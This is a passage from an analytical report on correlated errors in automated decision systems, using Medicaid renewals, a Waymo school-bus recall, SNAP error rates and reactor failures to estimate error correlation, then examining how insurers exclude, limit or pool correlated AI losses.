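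CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned of the fault on 30 August 2023 in a letter, *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023). Three weeks later, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had admitted to it. CMS required them to reinstate the people affected and to pause removals unless they could prevent further mistakes. An official expected that repairs might take some states several months, according to *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements* (Kozminski, 2023). The financial cost is unknown.

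About five months passed between the first removals and the letter, but the fault may have been much older. While states couldn't remove anyone, a system that tested eligibility by household did little visible harm, so some systems may have contained the mistake for years before the volume of removals exposed it. We know roughly when the fault began to hurt people, but not when somebody wrote the faulty rule.

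The states' estimate is incomplete. Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal Errors and Reinstate Children's Coverage* (2023), notes that Georgia had admitted the fault but was still working out how many people it had affected. Florida and Texas assured CMS that they were checking each person's eligibility separately. Texas had already removed between 500,000 and 750,000 children, but it rarely used automatic renewals, so the total excludes these removals, whether or not they were justified.

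This case suggests that dividing an agency's claims among separately built systems, as proposed earlier, may not prevent shared errors. The states run separate systems, yet well over half misapplied the same rule in the same year. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, people working apart can make the same mistake when a requirement is easy to get wrong. Some states may also have bought software from the same contractor.

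The separation still limited the damage. About 20 states didn't report the fault, and the number of people affected varied widely among those that did. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that it affected more than 100,000 people, according to Becker's *HHS: Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*. That leaves at most 300,000 of the 500,000 for the other 28 states, or fewer than 11,000 each on average.

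Under federal law, these were system errors. It is less clear whether programmers misread their instructions or correctly followed instructions based on state officials' misreading of the law. Either way, the outcome is the same for a child who lost coverage, but in the second case, testing the system against the state's own specification would again have found no error.

Healthcare Finance News reports that states had removed at least 7.1 million people by 20 September 2023. The 500,000 were about 7% of these. If each removal had independently had a 7% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrongful removals would also have been about 500,000, with a standard deviation of only about 700. A single total therefore can't show that errors were correlated. The evidence of correlation here is that the errors had a common cause and that states without it had no errors of this kind.

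### One software release in 3,067 cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the same software in all its cars. In December 2025 it recalled that software because the cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo describes how two parts of the system combined to produce the fault.

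The software had a feature that stopped cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the road while the bus still had its stop arm out. Nobody intended this behaviour, so unlike Robodebt it was plainly a system error.

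Most cars received the release in mid-September. Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The detection time was about three months from the release and two months from its wide use. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The correction went out over the air, so there were no repair visits to pay for. Any other costs are unpublished.

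Outsiders noticed the problem at about the same time. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a single news report from Atlanta. The agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were likely, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* in School Transportation News. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although installation wasn't complete until 17 November.

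Austin's violations can be roughly compared with what independent errors would produce. An opinion piece, School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, reports 25 violations over seven months. If the first 19 took about 13 weeks, the remaining six took about 17, including some holiday weeks. If the later rate is the normal one, about five violations would be expected in 13 weeks, and the chance of 19 or more independent violations would be less than one in half a million. This probability is approximate because the two counts come from different sources and the amount of driving changed, but chance is still a poor explanation for the autumn violations.

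According to the same article, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses 65 times as often as other vehicles, with one violation for every four Waymos and one for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi that drives all day meets far more school buses than a private car does. The article also reports that only 1% of human drivers repeat the offence, while Waymo's cars repeated it 24 times. This second comparison is more useful for estimating correlation because it treats the fleet as one driver with many cars.

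Incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB later began investigating another incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

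In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

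NHTSA said that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but this is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the new inquiry began nearly 51 weeks after that. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, about 85% would have come after the correction. If only a bare majority did, the weekly number fell by about 80%. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA did not disclose the total. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weekly number fell, or by how much.

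The January incident also shows why counting outcomes is risky, since a car passing a stopped bus looks the same on camera whether the cause is a faulty prediction or a remote worker's wrong answer. Atwood had the same problem with control rods. If the later incidents have many separate causes, they reflect the fleet's ordinary error rate. If they come from the original defect, the detection time is more than a year instead of two or three months.

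### Size and duration in common-shock terms

All 3,067 of Waymo's cars had the defect, but s is a share of decisions, and most of the cars' decisions don't involve school buses. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that the cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means 2,000 a week, the lowest reading, the cars had about 18,000 encounters in the nine weeks. Austin and Atlanta together documented 25 violations, about 0.1% of the encounters. Spread over a full year, that gives an s of 0.02%. The true figure could be several times higher, because few cities have cameras on every bus, or lower, because there may have been more encounters.

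The 7% figure for Medicaid is the share of removals that were wrong, but the relevant decisions also include successful renewals. CMS's *National Summary of Outcomes of Medicaid and CHIP Unwinding-Related Renewals* lists 7,257,058 people due for renewal in September 2023. If the previous five months averaged half that number, the faulty and sound systems together would have handled about 18 million people, and 500,000 is just under 3% of that total. Over twelve months at the same pace, s would be about 1%.

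| Case | Decisions counted | Share wrong while the defect lasted | Approximate s for a year | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fraud findings | 67% | 67% | 22 months |
| Robodebt | Debts based only on averaging | 100%, by the legal standard | 100% | 52 months |
| Medicaid | Renewals in all states | 3% | 1% | At least 5 months |
| Waymo | School bus encounters | 0.1% | 0.02% | 2–3 months, if the correction worked |

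The differences in s come largely from which decisions are counted. Michigan's 67% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The share of all decisions on unemployment claims would be far smaller, but the total number of decisions is unknown. If 1% of the benefit agency's million claims led to a fraud finding, a defect like Michigan's would make 6,700 decisions wrong in a year, for an s of 0.67%. Using 67% in the common-shock formula would model 670,000 errors instead.

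The longer cases also fit the model poorly, because it draws each year separately. Robodebt's defect affected five calendar years in a row, so an agency that budgets to recover in the year after a disaster could instead face a second and third disaster year. A defect that starts once a century and lasts four and a half years would affect four or five years in every hundred.

The defects in these cases all appeared after a change rather than at a random moment during routine operation. Michigan and Australia had launched new systems, Waymo had changed its software, and the states had resumed a process after three years. It may therefore be better to estimate the chance of a defect per change than per year. If each update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious defect, an agency that makes one update a year has a q of 0.1%, and one that updates monthly has a q of about 1.2%. But none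 of the reports includes the number of launches and updates that went well.

### Disasters get reports and quiet years don't

All four cases are known because something went badly wrong, so they aren't a random sample of defects. Larger defects are more likely to be noticed, as with Atwood's reactor shocks. Suppose nine out of ten defects spoil 0.1% of a year's claims and the tenth spoils 10%. The average is 1.1%. If the public learns of every large defect but only one in 20 small ones, the average among known defects is 6.9%, and only about one defect in seven is known.

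When estimating the worst year, we can tolerate missing small defects but not large ones, because the small ones add so little to the variance. Some kinds of large defect could easily stay hidden.

In all four cases, the people harmed, or somebody acting for them, had a reason to complain. People who are wrongly paid benefits because of a defect have no such reason, and people refused something they never knew they qualified for are unlikely to report it. Even when victims complain, the number of recorded errors depends on who counts them. Austin documented three times as many violations as Atlanta, but it had cameras on every bus, and the national Medicaid total depends on what each state admitted about itself.

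Known detection times are biased in a similar way. An agency that notices a faulty update after an hour and reverses it will rarely commission a public report, so quick detections are underrepresented and the known times skew long. Leaving out defects that nobody has found yet skews them short.

The main difficulty in estimating q, though, is that case reports don't give the denominator, which is the total number of agency-years. Suppose a researcher finds reports of ten disasters over a decade, each of which spoiled 1% of an agency's decisions for the year. If 100 comparable agencies were operating, there were 1,000 agency-years, and q is 1%. If there were 1,000 agencies, q is 0.1%. The reports would be identical either way. For the benefit agency, a q of 1% gives the worst year of 10,900 errors calculated earlier, while a q of 0.1% gives a worst year of about 1,070. To determine which value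 is right, the researcher would need records from all the agencies, including those that had no disasters.

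## Yearly records: estimating the correlation from data

A yearly record includes the years with few errors, which case reports leave out. With enough years of data, an agency can estimate the error correlation ρ from its own yearly error rates.

### From yearly rates to a correlation

The error correlation equals the variance of the yearly error rate divided by p(1 − p). But an agency never sees the underlying rate for a year. It sees the share of decisions that turned out wrong, which also contains binomial scatter. The estimate therefore takes s², the variance between the observed yearly rates, subtracts the scatter, and divides by p(1 − p):

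ρ ≈ [s² − p(1 − p)/n]/[p(1 − p)].

For large n, this is the variance formula in Hisakado and colleagues solved for ρ.

Suppose the benefit agency makes 900, 1,150, 1,020, 760 and 1,170 errors in five successive years, with a million decisions in each. The mean is 1,000. The squared deviations add up to 119,400, and dividing by four (one less than the number of years) gives a variance of 29,850. Independent errors would account for only 999 of this variance. Dividing the remaining 28,851 by a million squared and then by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.00003. The estimate is negative if the totals vary less than the binomial model predicts, in which case the record contains no sign of correlation.

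This calculation assumes that the agency knows about all its errors, but usually it knows only about those it finds by auditing a sample of m decisions. The sampling variance is then p(1 − p)/m, which replaces the binomial term in the formula. It equals the true variance between years when m is 1/ρ, so an agency with a ρ of 0.00003 would have to audit about 33,000 decisions a year just for the true variance to match the sampling variance. An agency that audits 1,000 decisions a year can learn little about any correlation below 0.001.

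### Twelve years of food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. State agencies use caseworkers and computer systems to decide who qualifies and how much they receive. Each month the agencies review a random sample of their cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks some of these.

USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) reports a national payment error rate of 11.68% for that year, based on 17,311 federal reviews. The standard error, which measures the audit's sampling noise, was 0.25 percentage points. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2019* (2024) covers the earlier years, and USDA (2025) and USDA (2026) announced the two latest rates.

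| Fiscal years | National payment error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 3.81%, 3.80%, 3.42%, 3.20%, 3.66% |
| 2015–2016 | Not published |
| 2017–2019 | 6.30%, 6.80%, 7.36% |
| 2020–2021 | Not published |
| 2022–2025 | 11.54%, 11.68%, 10.93%, 10.62% |

The next table applies the method to different parts of this series, subtracting the 2023 standard error in every year. The last two columns convert each ρ to an error rate of 0.1% by holding the latent correlation fixed, as with the prompt wordings in the section on experiments.

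| Years used | Standard deviation between years | ρ | ρ at an error rate of 0.1% | Standard deviation for a million claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.4 points | 0.018 | 0.001 | 980 |
| 2017–2025 | 2.4 points | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 500 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.5 points | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 120 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.5 points | 0.0002 | 0.000006 | 80 |

Errors are not independent in any row. SNAP had about 22 million cases in an average month of 2023. If errors in those cases were independent and the underlying error rate never changed, the true national rate would vary by only about 0.007 percentage points from year to year. Audit noise adds to the variation in the published rates, but it does not explain the observed spread. Even for 2022 to 2025, the period with the least variation, there is less than a 1% chance that audit noise would produce a spread as large as the observed one. People make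 many of SNAP's decisions, so replacing software with caseworkers does not by itself make errors independent.

The size of ρ is much less certain, since the highest estimate is nearly 100 times the lowest. Most of the variation in the yearly rates comes from two large rises, from 3.66% to 6.30% and from 7.36% to 11.54%, and the estimate depends on whether these count as ordinary variation. A manager who already knows last year's rate might care only about the change since then. The typical change between consecutive published years was 0.43 percentage points, and audit noise alone would produce 0.35. But this comparison leaves out both large rises, because they happened while USDA was publishing no rates.

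### Changing errors and changing measurements

Part of the first rise probably came from a change in measurement. USDA withheld the rates for 2015 and 2016 after reviews of how states were checking their own cases. Florida's rate rose from 0.42% in 2014 to 6.42% in 2017, and Texas's rose from 0.63% to 4.13%. When USDA (2019) announced the 2018 rate, an official credited reforms to the measurement system for making the figures reliable again. The stability of the early rates may therefore reflect how states reviewed cases as much as how they decided them.

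The second rise is more likely to be real. Congress let states stop their reviews during the pandemic, and when the reviews resumed, state agencies had staff vacancy rates as high as 25% and trouble training new caseworkers, according to USDA. These shared causes affected many states in the same year. But the measurement also changed again. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* notes that in 2022 reviewers began counting the entire benefit as an error in certain cases.

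The threshold for ignoring small errors also changed, from $50 to $37 in 2014 and then to $54 by 2023. Applying one set of review rules to all the old case files would give a cleaner estimate, but that would require the files, not just the published rates.

The payment error rate also differs from a per-case error rate because it is weighted by dollar amount. It is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits issued, so a $300 mistake counts three times as much as a $100 one. In 2023, 16.07% of cases contained a payment error. If the share of cases with an error had risen and fallen in proportion to the payment error rate, ρ for the full series would be about 0.026 instead of 0.018.

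USDA attributes 57% of the 2023 errors to agencies and 42% to clients, for example when a household fails to report new income, so not all of these errors are wrong decisions by the agency. In *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, a quality control expert told CBS News that payment errors are mostly unintentional and arise from complex rules and reporting duties. A complex rule can be a common cause of errors by both clients and caseworkers.

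USDA has a separate measure for refusals and terminations, which counts cases instead of weighting errors by money. It gives the share of cases in which the state made the wrong decision or broke a procedural rule. That share rose from 23.27% in 2016 to 44.52% in 2023. It includes correct refusals with defective notices, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused food. The six published values give a ρ of about 0.03, much the same as the money-weighted series.

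### The missing denominator

Unlike case reports, the state figures include agencies where nothing went wrong, so they can be used to calculate how often large increases occur. USDA publishes a rate for each of 53 agencies (the states, Washington, D.C., Guam and the Virgin Islands). Nine times between 2010 and 2023, an agency's rate rose by more than 10 points from one published figure to the next. Over 689 agency-years, that is 1.3% a year. Counting only changes between consecutive years, there were two such increases in 371 agency-years, or 0.5%.

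These frequencies are high for a defect that spoils at least a tenth of an agency's payments, but neither percentage is a dependable forecast for a normal decade. Eight of the nine jumps appear in the figures for 2022 or 2023, after the pandemic and the change in counting, so the 53 agencies were not independent experiments.

New Jersey's payment error rate had the largest jump between consecutive years, from 6.24% in 2022 to 35.70% in 2023. The state agency caused 84% of the errors. A miscellaneous category accounted for 76% of them, compared with 14% nationally, which suggests that one problem caused most of the increase. The new counting rule may have magnified the increase. Only 31% of New Jersey's cases contained an error, which is lower than the payment error rate, so the average mistake must have exceeded the average benefit. Nationally, the average mistake was about 73% of the average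 benefit.

The national rate rose by just 0.14 points. New Jersey pays out less than 2% of SNAP benefits, and its jump added about 0.54 points to the national rate, but large falls in Maryland, North Carolina and elsewhere offset most of that. Shocks to different agencies partly cancel, as in the model with separate groups of claims, but the effects of a year of staff shortages across the country do not.

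### Reactor failure records

The nuclear industry has made the longest systematic effort to count shared failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of them, and regulators from several countries have pooled their reports through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since the 1990s. Each report covers a group of similar components, such as the emergency pumps at one plant, and records how many failed or deteriorated, why, and how far apart in time the failures occurred.

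Engineers use these reports to estimate β, the fraction of component failures that come from shared events. Suppose two-pump plants report a total of 45 failures of a single pump and three events that disabled both pumps. The shared events account for six of the 51 pump failures, so β is about 12%. Published estimates for pumps, valves and diesel generators mostly range from a few percent to about 20%, and engineers often assume 10% when they have no better figure.

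The estimates are imprecise because shared events are rare. If the three events arrived independently of one another, the 95% interval for their expected number is 0.6 to 8.8. The corresponding range for β is 3% to 28%, even though the plants have reported 51 failed pumps.

The benefit agency can't estimate its ρ from the reactor figures, because ρ also depends on the share of claims that each defect affects. With a β of 10%, ρ would be 0.001 if each defect affected 1% of the year's claims, but only 0.00001 if each affected 0.01%.

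However, the agency could copy the recording method by logging the cause of every error it found and the number of claims each cause affected. It would then learn about small defects long before they showed up in yearly totals. Rare large defects would be missing from the log until one occurred.

### How little ten years reveal

A shock that comes once in 100 years on average has a 90% chance of not appearing in a ten-year record, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904. An agency would need about 300 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

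Tasche's upper confidence bound for bank defaults can also be applied to yearly records of shocks. At 95% confidence, ten years without a shock rule out only yearly shock probabilities above 26%. Equally shock-free records from 100 similar agencies over the same ten years would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only if the agencies don't share software, rules or other causes of failure.

Estimates of the variance are also imprecise. If yearly rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval from ten years of data runs from about half the estimated variance to 3.3 times it. With four years, the upper end is about 14 times the estimate. For SNAP between 2022 and 2025, the resulting interval for ρ is 0.00002 to 0.0035. Even that interval is too narrow if the rates follow a trend, because the calculation treats each year as an independent draw.

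The variance estimate is less precise when yearly rates have a skewed distribution. With ten years of data, its standard error is 47% of the true variance if the rates are normally distributed and 91% if they are exponentially distributed, as they approximately are in the beta-binomial model when p is 0.1% and ρ is 0.001.

With a common shock, an estimate from ten years of records is almost certain to be wrong. In the earlier example, a defect hits 1% of claims once a century and the true ρ is 0.00099. Ten years of records have a 90% chance of containing no shock, and the estimate is then close to zero. There is a 9% chance that they contain one, which makes the estimate about 0.005, five times too high.

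New Jersey's record shows how much one year can change the estimate. Its nine published rates from 2010 to 2022 average 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They give a ρ of roughly 0.01 after allowing about one point for each audit's standard error. Adding the 2023 rate, which is 13 standard deviations above the earlier average, raises ρ to about 0.14. New Jersey is an extreme case, but nothing in its rates up to 2022 suggested that it would become one. Idaho's ten rates all lie between 1.25% and 3.44% and give a ρ of about 0.0008, which audit noise alone could explain.

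### Systems that change every few months

If an operator replaces an AI model every few months, no version has a long record. Analysts can instead treat each version as a separate draw, so that four versions a year provide 20 error rates, rather than five, in five years. If the versions' error rates vary independently and each version handles a quarter of the year's cases, the variance of the yearly rate is a quarter of the variance between versions, which lowers ρ by the same factor.

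More data points only partly solve the problem, because the method assumes that the next version will resemble the earlier ones. A new model may have a different design, or the operator may give it harder cases because it performed better in tests. Versions can also share a defect that comes from the same data feed or instructions, in which case 20 versions aren't 20 independent draws.

No AI developer or deployer appears to publish a series that would allow a sound estimate of ρ. Waymo reports crashes and miles driven, but many crashes are other drivers' fault. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but those reports go back only a few years. A usable series would include, for each period, the number of decisions, the error rate in a random audit and the audit's standard error, along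 with the dates of any changes to the model, its instructions or the review rules.

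## Market practice: how insurers treat correlated AI losses

Insurers must decide how much capital to hold for a bad year, even though nobody has published the yearly records needed to estimate ρ for AI systems. Premiums cover average losses, and capital covers losses above the average. Selling more policies reduces the capital an insurer needs per policy, but only if its customers' losses don't occur together.

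### Pooling and capital

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses a policy against errors by their AI systems. Each business has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, so the insurer expects 100 claims a year, an average of $10,000 per policy. If losses are independent, the 1-in-200 year has 126 claims. The insurer needs capital for the extra 26, which comes to $2,600 per policy. With 40,000 policies, the capital needed per policy would fall to about $1,300.

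Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, which fails in 1% of years and costs each business $1 million when it does. The expected loss is still $10,000 per policy, but the 1-in-200 year has 10,000 claims, and selling more policies no longer reduces the capital per policy. The table adds a case in between, where each business has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss and a shared failure hits 10% of the businesses once a century. The premiums assume that investors want a 10% yearly return on capital and leave out the insurer's expenses.

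| Losses | ρ | Claims in the worst year | Capital per policy | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 126 | $2,600 | $10,300 |
| One tenth from a shared failure | 0.01 | 1,090 | $99,000 | $19,900 |
| Fully shared | 1 | 10,000 | $990,000 | $109,000 |

Few businesses would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. In the intermediate case, where nine tenths of expected losses are independent, the insurer still needs 38 times as much capital as it would with no shared failure. The benefit agency is in a similar position, except that it handles claims instead of policies and relies on spare staff and money instead of capital.

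The table uses the 1-in-200 year because Solvency II does. According to the rule as EIOPA reproduces it, capital for existing business has to cover only unexpected losses, so the example subtracts the expected claims. Under this working definition, a worst year is tolerable if the insurer can pay for it out of its own funds.

The rule covers only "quantifiable" risks, and a shared model failure with no loss history is hard to quantify. The rule can also miss rarer disasters, such as the benefit agency's once-in-a-thousand-years defect.

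### Exclusions

Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. He said they couldn't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", as quoted in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The total matters more than the number of losses. A thousand losses of $400,000 would cost no more than the single large one, but a thousand losses of $400 million would cost $400 billion.

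The Financial Times also reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff could trigger the exclusion simply by mentioning AI in a complaint. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option.

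Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has made exclusions much easier to adopt. Its three optional forms for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verisk's description of them. CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. CG 35 08 removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

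These forms exclude losses based on the technology involved, whether or not the losses are correlated. They would exclude a single false statement by one company's chatbot, but probably not the errors of a fixed-rule system such as Michigan's fraud software. Some other exclusions extend to "similar automated decision-making systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

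The most detailed count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the records cover several kinds of insurance, including umbrella and professional liability policies. Bloomberg Law repeats the 2,369 figure as if it covered only general liability.

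The count is a poor measure of how many insurers are involved, because one insurer can file the same exclusion in dozens of states. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed. CSIS also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests.

A record also does not show that any customer's policy contains the exclusion. In July 2026 a person who helped write Verisk's forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and Bloomberg Law later described the rollout as limited. An AIG spokesman said in October that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. If other insurers do the same, many of the 4,078 records reflect routine paperwork rather than a decision about AI. Verisk is considering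 further exclusions for AI agents.

### The cover that remains

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. These are the limits and restrictions that CSIS, Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times report:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed level | Up to $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents that pass its certification | Up to $50 million |
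| Armilla | Model errors, hallucinations, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act | 2.5% of the policy's limit |
| Chubb | Certain AI incidents | Excludes "widespread" events |

OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks. The head of Testudo, another specialist insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

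A limit on each policy doesn't cap an insurer's total loss from a shared failure. If an insurer sold 1,000 policies with $50 million limits and one model failure exhausted them all, it would owe $50 billion. Munich Re, whose researchers ran the experiment on correlated model errors described earlier, ties its premiums to how much customers use a model and collects regular performance reports. The reports could help it detect a shared problem early, but they don't make losses independent.

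Chubb's restriction deals with correlation directly. If the insurer in the example excluded the shared failure, its expected claims would fall by 10% and the capital it needs would fall by about 97%. The policy would be much cheaper, but customers would have no cover for a failure that hit them all at once.

Insurers may already cover shared failures without having priced the risk. According to Aon, more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under "silent" policies, which neither include nor exclude AI. A shared failure could bring claims under thousands of these policies, and courts would decide only afterward which policies had to pay.

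### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations by whether an insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, or left the matter unclear. They used language models to help find sources. In 969 combinations they found no relevant public position. Of the other 461, insurers claimed cover in 243, left it unclear in 127 and excluded the threat in 91.

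One of the threats is the failure of a model that many businesses share. None of the products clearly covers it, and none covers the combined losses of many policyholders. Leung and colleagues conclude that this threat fails three of their six conditions for insurability: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and customers could not afford the premium. The premium is unaffordable largely because losses are not independent, as with the $109,000 premium above.

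This conclusion comes from an argument, not from the classification. Leung and colleagues reason that every business using a failed model suffers at the same time "by construction". In the common-shock model, that amounts to setting s, the share of cases a defect hits, at 100%. Real defects can hit a much smaller share. Waymo's faulty release was in all of its cars but caused errors in few of their decisions.

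They also treat ordinary hallucinations as independent losses, although one of their examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain prompts. An insurer can't tell from a single hallucination claim whether the failure was independent or shared. It would have to compare claims from several customers of the same provider.

Leung and colleagues' map has no data from contracts or claims. If a product page lists hallucination as a covered risk, they count it as covered, even if the contract has conditions that would rule out most claims. They therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound. Contracts can be much narrower than the advertising. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a model listed in the contract, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain.

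A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may go unreported, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat the number of products covering a threat as a measure of how often it occurs.

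### Exclusions as evidence of correlation

The exclusions and Kalinich's remarks show that insurers worry about correlated losses and don't know how to price them. They don't provide an estimate of ρ, because an insurer that put the yearly chance of a shared failure at 1% might file the same exclusion as one that had no idea.

Insurers also have reasons to exclude AI that would apply even if losses were independent. The cost of a false or fabricated output has no stable average. CSIS's examples range from C$812 for a discount invented by Air Canada's chatbot to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. Insurers often can't see how their customers use AI, so they can't charge careless ones more. The number of lawsuits is also rising quickly. Fear of correlation can't fully explain an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, which removes independent losses along with shared ones. That fear alone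 would justify something closer to Chubb's restriction.

Insurers also have a commercial motive to remove AI from their standard policies, because they can then sell the cover separately. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to charge an additional premium for AI risks. She also points out that broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

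John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has its own interest in whether insurers adopt such exclusions. A French version of the report, *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance* (Saini), adds his remark that there have been very few claims so far and that the industry needs to understand better how the risks accumulate. With so few claims, neither side has much loss experience to cite.

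Prices would be better evidence than exclusions. Suppose an insurer sold the policy in the example both with and without cover for shared failures. The full policy would cost $19,900 and the restricted one about $9,250. Shared failures add only $1,000 to expected losses, so most of the difference would be the cost of capital for the worst year. An outsider could use the two prices to estimate how large a shared loss the insurer was preparing for. As with the credit prices discussed earlier, the estimate would also include a premium for bearing risk.

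### Proposals for a public backstop

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers would not cover correlated disasters. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism pool in 1993. CSIS proposes preparing an arrangement for AI modelled on the US nuclear one. Each company would cover a first layer of losses, the industry would jointly cover a second, and the federal government would cover only losses beyond both. AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, have suggested a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

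A backstop moves losses in the worst years to taxpayers, who can spread the cost over a longer period than an insurer can, but the losses remain just as correlated. Using several models instead of one could lower the correlation, and Leung and colleagues expect businesses to try this long before governments act. But the tests of language models showed that two suppliers may sell models that make almost identical errors.

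Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worry about uninsurable AI is exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. CSIS's reply leaves out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to pay for a second supplier, even in years when no rescue comes. AIUC and its co-authors warn that the American terrorism insurance scheme has had this effect, which is one reason to make companies and the industry pay first.

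The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because the American scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while a defective model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in every industry. Somebody would have to certify that those losses had the same cause and that their total had passed the threshold. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion, and they settled in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what counts as a model failure, how large the combined losses must be, and who decides.

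## What per-case error rate keeps the worst year tolerable

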